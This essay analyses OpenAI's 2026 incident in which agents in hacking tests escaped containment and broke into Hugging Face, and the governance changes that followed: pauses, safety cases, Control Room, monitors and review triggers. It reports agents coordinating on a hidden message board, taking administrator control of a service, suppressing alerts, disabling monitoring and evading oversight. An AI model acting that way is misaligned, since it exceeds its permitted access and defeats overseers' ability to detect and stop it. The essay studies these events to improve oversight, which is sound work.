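OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the tests as routine. The company ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and left out the filters that customers' versions have. The report's description of the test setup doesn't name anyone who approved the tests. When a test is routine, perhaps nobody has to approve each round, and the engineer who wants the result also decides whether the conditions are safe.

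OpenAI had several chances to stop its hacking tests. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent, a model working on a task by itself, using an improvised message board. The team also noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security tool's alarm to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs over two days, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At that point, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

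The next day agents got onto the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, and stopped the tests. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It had overlooked one snapshot from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

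The advice of 27 June was probably hard to get right, though it is easy to criticise now. On-call staff see many harmless alarms, and this one could be explained innocently because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A rule written before the test would have helped, for example to stop the run after any activity outside the test environment until a safety reviewer had looked at it.

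The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because OpenAI had more evidence and more time. Two days after finding agents in control of one of its own systems, it gave similar agents the same kind of task. No reviewer could have predicted the flaw the agents used next, because nobody had discovered it yet. But a second-line reviewer with the power to hold the restart could have asked what the agents had been trying to do and whether they might have other ways of doing it.

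A reviewer could also have asked for a time limit on the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. The people who built the test had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, and agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. Removing the unsolved tasks altogether would be worse than limiting the time spent on them, since testers need to know when a model first solves one.

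METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page outside review in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore didn't cover the advice of 27 June. OpenAI was fairly generous with access for the period it did cover. According to METR (2026), its team had planned to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

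METR has since called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. This could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower early investigations of the basic facts. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is reviewing its own procedures, so the people who made the decisions in May and June, or their managers, are probably also judging those decisions.

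California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested it. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the figure is roughly right, OpenAI probably had enough minor cases before July for someone assigned to read them together to see a pattern.

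### Tests at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's defence has some support. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that software published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during tests.

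Prior approval would have done little to prevent a misconfigured test, because the test runs under different conditions from the ones approved. A more useful check would be for someone other than the engineer who set up the test to confirm, just before it starts, that the environment matches the plan. This takes much less work than a full safety review, and it would suit tests that a company runs every week.

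At least three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the disclosure. Internal auditors could shorten such intervals by regularly sampling test logs. They would only need to check whether any test had connected to something outside its environment, not judge whether a model was dangerous.

### The pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused all use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, which triggered the 2025 rule. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company paused internal Astra work until it met stricter security controls.

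The table lists OpenAI's main stops. The August entries come mostly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the restart on 28 August comes from its later *Path to Astra*.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it did or wanted before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The hacking tests, then the research model behind the incident | Separate decisions on each job, with tighter limits and monitoring |
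| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | A move to more secure environments, with safety research first |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs, tests of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
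| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training without live internet access |

Most of these stops were reactions to problems. The hold on the largest run was closer to a checkpoint, because OpenAI wanted particular kinds of evidence before starting the run. But the August post does not specify a result that would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a strict review or a short delay.

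On 20 September, 23 days after that hold ended, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. This may not have been the run that OpenAI had held back, but the incident shows that weeks of repairs had left gaps. The repairs had also greatly improved detection. The alarm came within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, whereas in July agents had first reached the internet 11 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them.

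Anthropic also paused some work. It announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic told TechCrunch that this delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. If so, the delay is a rarer kind of pause, because no accident forced it.

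No law required OpenAI to pause. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face incident apparently would not even be reportable under the state laws of California, New York or Illinois. The company deserves credit for acting anyway, but executives can end a voluntary pause whenever a rival gets too close.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

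"Should be required" is weaker than "is required", and it leaves open who would impose the requirement. Because the wording is "continuing" rather than "starting", a run could begin without documentation, and reviewers would come in once there was a partly trained model to examine. There is a good argument for this, since a model's behaviour after a week of training is better evidence than a forecast. But by then the company has spent a week's money, and the model has had a week with whatever tools the training gave it. A shorter document before the start and a fuller one early in the run would avoid having to choose between the two.

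OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. It was still working on the framework for putting the idea into practice at the company.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would check training data with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit their environment. They would track how well a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of recognition that block further work. After a safety analysis, they would let model snapshots from the run attack their own containment. They would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. An alarm would page a person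 and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so internal and public deployment need their own rules.

A safety case would use these measures to support one claim, such as that a particular run will not do serious damage outside its environment. The research team might argue that its training does not reward rule-breaking, that the containment would hold even if it did, and that monitors would catch an escape in time. The team would need evidence for each argument, such as a reviewed sample of graded tasks, a week of failed escape attempts by a recent snapshot, and staged escapes that the monitors noticed.

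A good reviewer would ask whether these safeguards could all fail together. Suppose the containment fails in one run out of 20, and the monitors miss one escape out of 10. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 200. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the figure rises to one run out of 40. This is a realistic worry. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

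Under the three lines model, the research team would write the safety case because it owns the risk of the run. Second-line reviewers would look for flaws in it, ideally with enough computing power to run their own tests, and internal auditors would later compare old cases with what happened in the runs. If a case predicted that monitors would catch every escape, and one escape went unnoticed for a day, the auditors should find out whether anybody revised the next case.

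### The three stages of November

By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with the safety reviews described earlier in between.

The move to internal deployment matters most for containment. During research, the model works offline with limited permissions. Once it is in internal use, employees can let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on monitoring. The reviewer therefore has to judge how the model will behave when it could do real damage, using evidence from an environment too restricted to allow it.

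The November wording covers more of a model's life cycle than the 2025 framework did, but it makes the Safety Advisory Group's involvement optional. Neither deployment review applies to a model that never leaves the research stage. The model behind the July incident might never have left that stage, since only a few researchers used it and OpenAI had no plans to release it. For such a model, the important control is Control Room, a central system for starting and stopping research jobs.

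The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how Control Room works. Each research job has its own identifier, and any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room. If someone has stopped the job, permission is denied, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, no model can answer until it is working again. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system.

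Most of the company's earlier procedures had no real lock like this one. It would have let responders in July stop a whole group of tests without finding each one. Its value as a checkpoint depends on who approves the justifications and how much each one covers. If research leads approve their own teams' jobs, the second line is not involved. If a single justification covers "hacking tests" for a year, engineers could restart them two days after a serious failure without asking anyone. A justification should therefore lapse after an incident.

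The following table matches OpenAI's rules to the nearest line. OpenAI does not use these terms, so the last column applies the IIA's definitions.

| Decision | OpenAI's rule by November 2026 | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | Stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, in a safety case | First line, if the research team writes the case |
| Run an agent in research | An approved safety justification | First or second, depending on who approves |
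| Respond to a serious alarm | Safety, security and research teams should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem | First and second together |
| Move to internal or external deployment | A safety review, which the Safety Advisory Group may join | Second, where the group takes part |
| Oversee these decisions | The board's safety committee | Governing body |
| Check afterwards whether staff followed the rules | No published requirement for internal audit | Third line missing |

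Outside assessors fill part of this last gap. Under the agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, another of the four assessors, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests, and can read documents from its safety cases. According to ITPro, OpenAI links these assessments to its commitments under the White House accord.

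These investigations of models and tests are useful, but Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central task of a third line. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement also makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well, but their dismissal may lead them to judge it harshly. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come a little closer to a governance audit because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

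From January 2028, Illinois will require developers to have outside auditors check whether they follow their own safety plans, according to Transformer, though the auditors will not have to judge whether the plans are adequate. If OpenAI appointed its own auditors before then, they would have good records to work with. They could match each job identifier in Control Room with its justification, compare the dates, and measure how long staff took to pause a job after each serious alarm.

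### What should trigger a checkpoint on training

Computing power is the simplest trigger, because a company has to book it before a run. The EU and California both use it to decide which models their rules cover. OpenAI uses such legal thresholds to decide when its Frontier Governance Framework applies, but not when its Preparedness Framework does.

Computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, an older and generally less capable model. OpenAI had put more effort into later training, such as reinforcement learning, instead of a larger initial run. A company that reviewed only runs larger than its last one would not have reviewed GPT-5.

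The research model in the July incident is an even better example. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, and both qualities contributed to the incident.

In late November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on ability. Ability would be measured mainly by perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) raised to the power −1/n. With four words and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were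 choosing between four equally likely words.

Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger for reviewing initial training. That stage trains the model to predict text, which perplexity measures, and developers can often forecast a large run's perplexity from smaller runs. A company could therefore ask for a review before the large run begins, when a refusal would waste the least money.

Perplexity is much less suitable for reinforcement learning. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories will struggle to compare their values. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but it calculated the values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Any agreement between competitors would need a common test text and an independent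 party to measure perplexity.

The next table applies several possible triggers to the July research model.

| Trigger | Would it have caused a review of the July model? |
|---|---|
| More computing power than the last reviewed model | Probably not, since it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Lower perplexity than the last reviewed model | Probably not, if its new strengths came from reinforcement learning |
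| A high score on a hacking test | Yes, but only after the test that caused the trouble |
| A new aim in training, such as persistence | Yes, before the run |
| A test with safeguards removed | Yes, before each new kind of test |
| A restart after a serious incident | Yes, on 7 July |

A company should probably use the first of these triggers together with the last three. Computing power would catch the large runs, where surprises are most likely, and the others would catch small runs with a risky purpose. The company would also need limits on what counts as new, because a large laboratory runs many small experiments that change the aims of training in minor ways. Reviewers could approve a standard environment once and let small experiments use it freely, as long as nobody adds tools, loosens the containment or trains a much more capable model in it.

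Altman and Brockman propose that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A developer could apply the same idea without an international agreement. For example, it might let training continue while its monitors catch at least 95% of staged violations, and send the run back to reviewers if the share drops below that.

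### Approval before a run and monitoring during it

OpenAI's experience gives some evidence on how the two approaches compare. The most worrying behaviour of the July model developed during training, so a reviewer approving a run beforehand could not have seen it. When OpenAI later examined one of the runs that produced the model, it found that the model had probed its environment in forbidden ways more and more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

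Monitoring at the time would also have missed much of it. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor every test or training run in which models used tools. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

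OpenAI then replayed the July activity through its new monitors. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect the next one. An early alarm is also of little use if staff then let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June after investigating an alarm.

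OpenAI's August rule addresses this problem. After a highest-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule works like a small checkpoint in the middle of a run, because the teams now have to justify continuing rather than pausing. It also settles most disagreements in favour of caution, because the teams have not established that an alarm is false if one of them still thinks the danger is real.

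The September incident was an early test of the rule. OpenAI reported that its monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alarm three minutes later. The rule allows 30 minutes for the decision, so the run should have stopped no later than about 48 minutes after the escape. California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. If both accounts are right, the pause came more than an hour late. OpenAI has since allowed the monitor, itself an AI model, to order Control Room to stop a run without waiting for a person.

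Automatic stops will produce false alarms, and staff who lose a day's training to one will ask for less sensitive monitors. The people who run the training should not decide alone how many false alarms are acceptable. Setting that limit before a run begins is a good task for the second line.

Reviewers could set other limits in the same way. In an invented example, they approve a 40-day run on condition that the model attempts a forbidden action in no more than two out of every 10,000 tasks. On day 12 the monitors count three. The run pauses, the research team finds that a faulty set of tasks rewarded cheating, and the reviewers allow the run to resume from a day 9 snapshot. The monitors provide evidence that nobody had at the start, and because the limit was agreed before the run, the research team cannot reinterpret it to protect 12 days of work.

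### The costs, and the case against

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, though this varies a good deal. If a training run uses 50,000 chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks, the monitors would need about 10,000 more. eWeek argues that such costs will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. Monitoring should add about the same share of computing power for large and small developers, since it grows with the run, but fixed costs, such as a security team that can respond at any hour, are a heavier burden for a small company.

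The two-week and 11-day pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third, although they covered different kinds of work. That is about half of the seven weeks that a leading model usually stays ahead. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that it accepted this competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It favours common standards for this reason, but leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do.

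Training without internet access has practical drawbacks. Before OpenAI made the change, one of its security engineers explained on X that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to wherever the data centres were, such as Iowa. He doubted that this was worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI found an easier option. In October, InfoCom reported that OpenAI had built simulated websites and a large indexed collection of stored web pages for its models to use during training. Models can learn many of the same skills this way without live internet access, although Adler's objection still applies to isolating data centres completely.

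A more basic objection is that checkpoints on training runs would miss the incidents that prompted them. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer happened during tests. Even an excellent safety case for the start of a training run might not have covered a hacking test two months later. This is a good reason to review risky tests and restarts as well as training runs, but a weaker reason to leave out the runs, since the July model learned some of its bad habits in training and the September escape happened during a training run.

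Delays can also hold back safety research, because the people who study a model's misbehaviour need to run it. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment work into its new environments first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that many other Astra jobs were still waiting. Putting safety work first is sensible as long as reviewers check that its environment meets the same standard, since the July tests were also safety work.

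Safety cases may give a false impression of rigour. An aircraft engineer can use decades of failures to estimate how likely a part is to break, but an AI researcher may be arguing about a model unlike any before it. Reviewers could therefore approve well-written documents about risks that nobody can measure. OpenAI seems aware of this, since it calls the guidelines early and expects them to change. For now, a safety case is probably most useful for making somebody write down assumptions, such as "no agent can communicate with another during this test". By 5 July OpenAI's responders had evidence against that assumption. If it had been a written condition of the test, they would have had a reason to keep the test closed.
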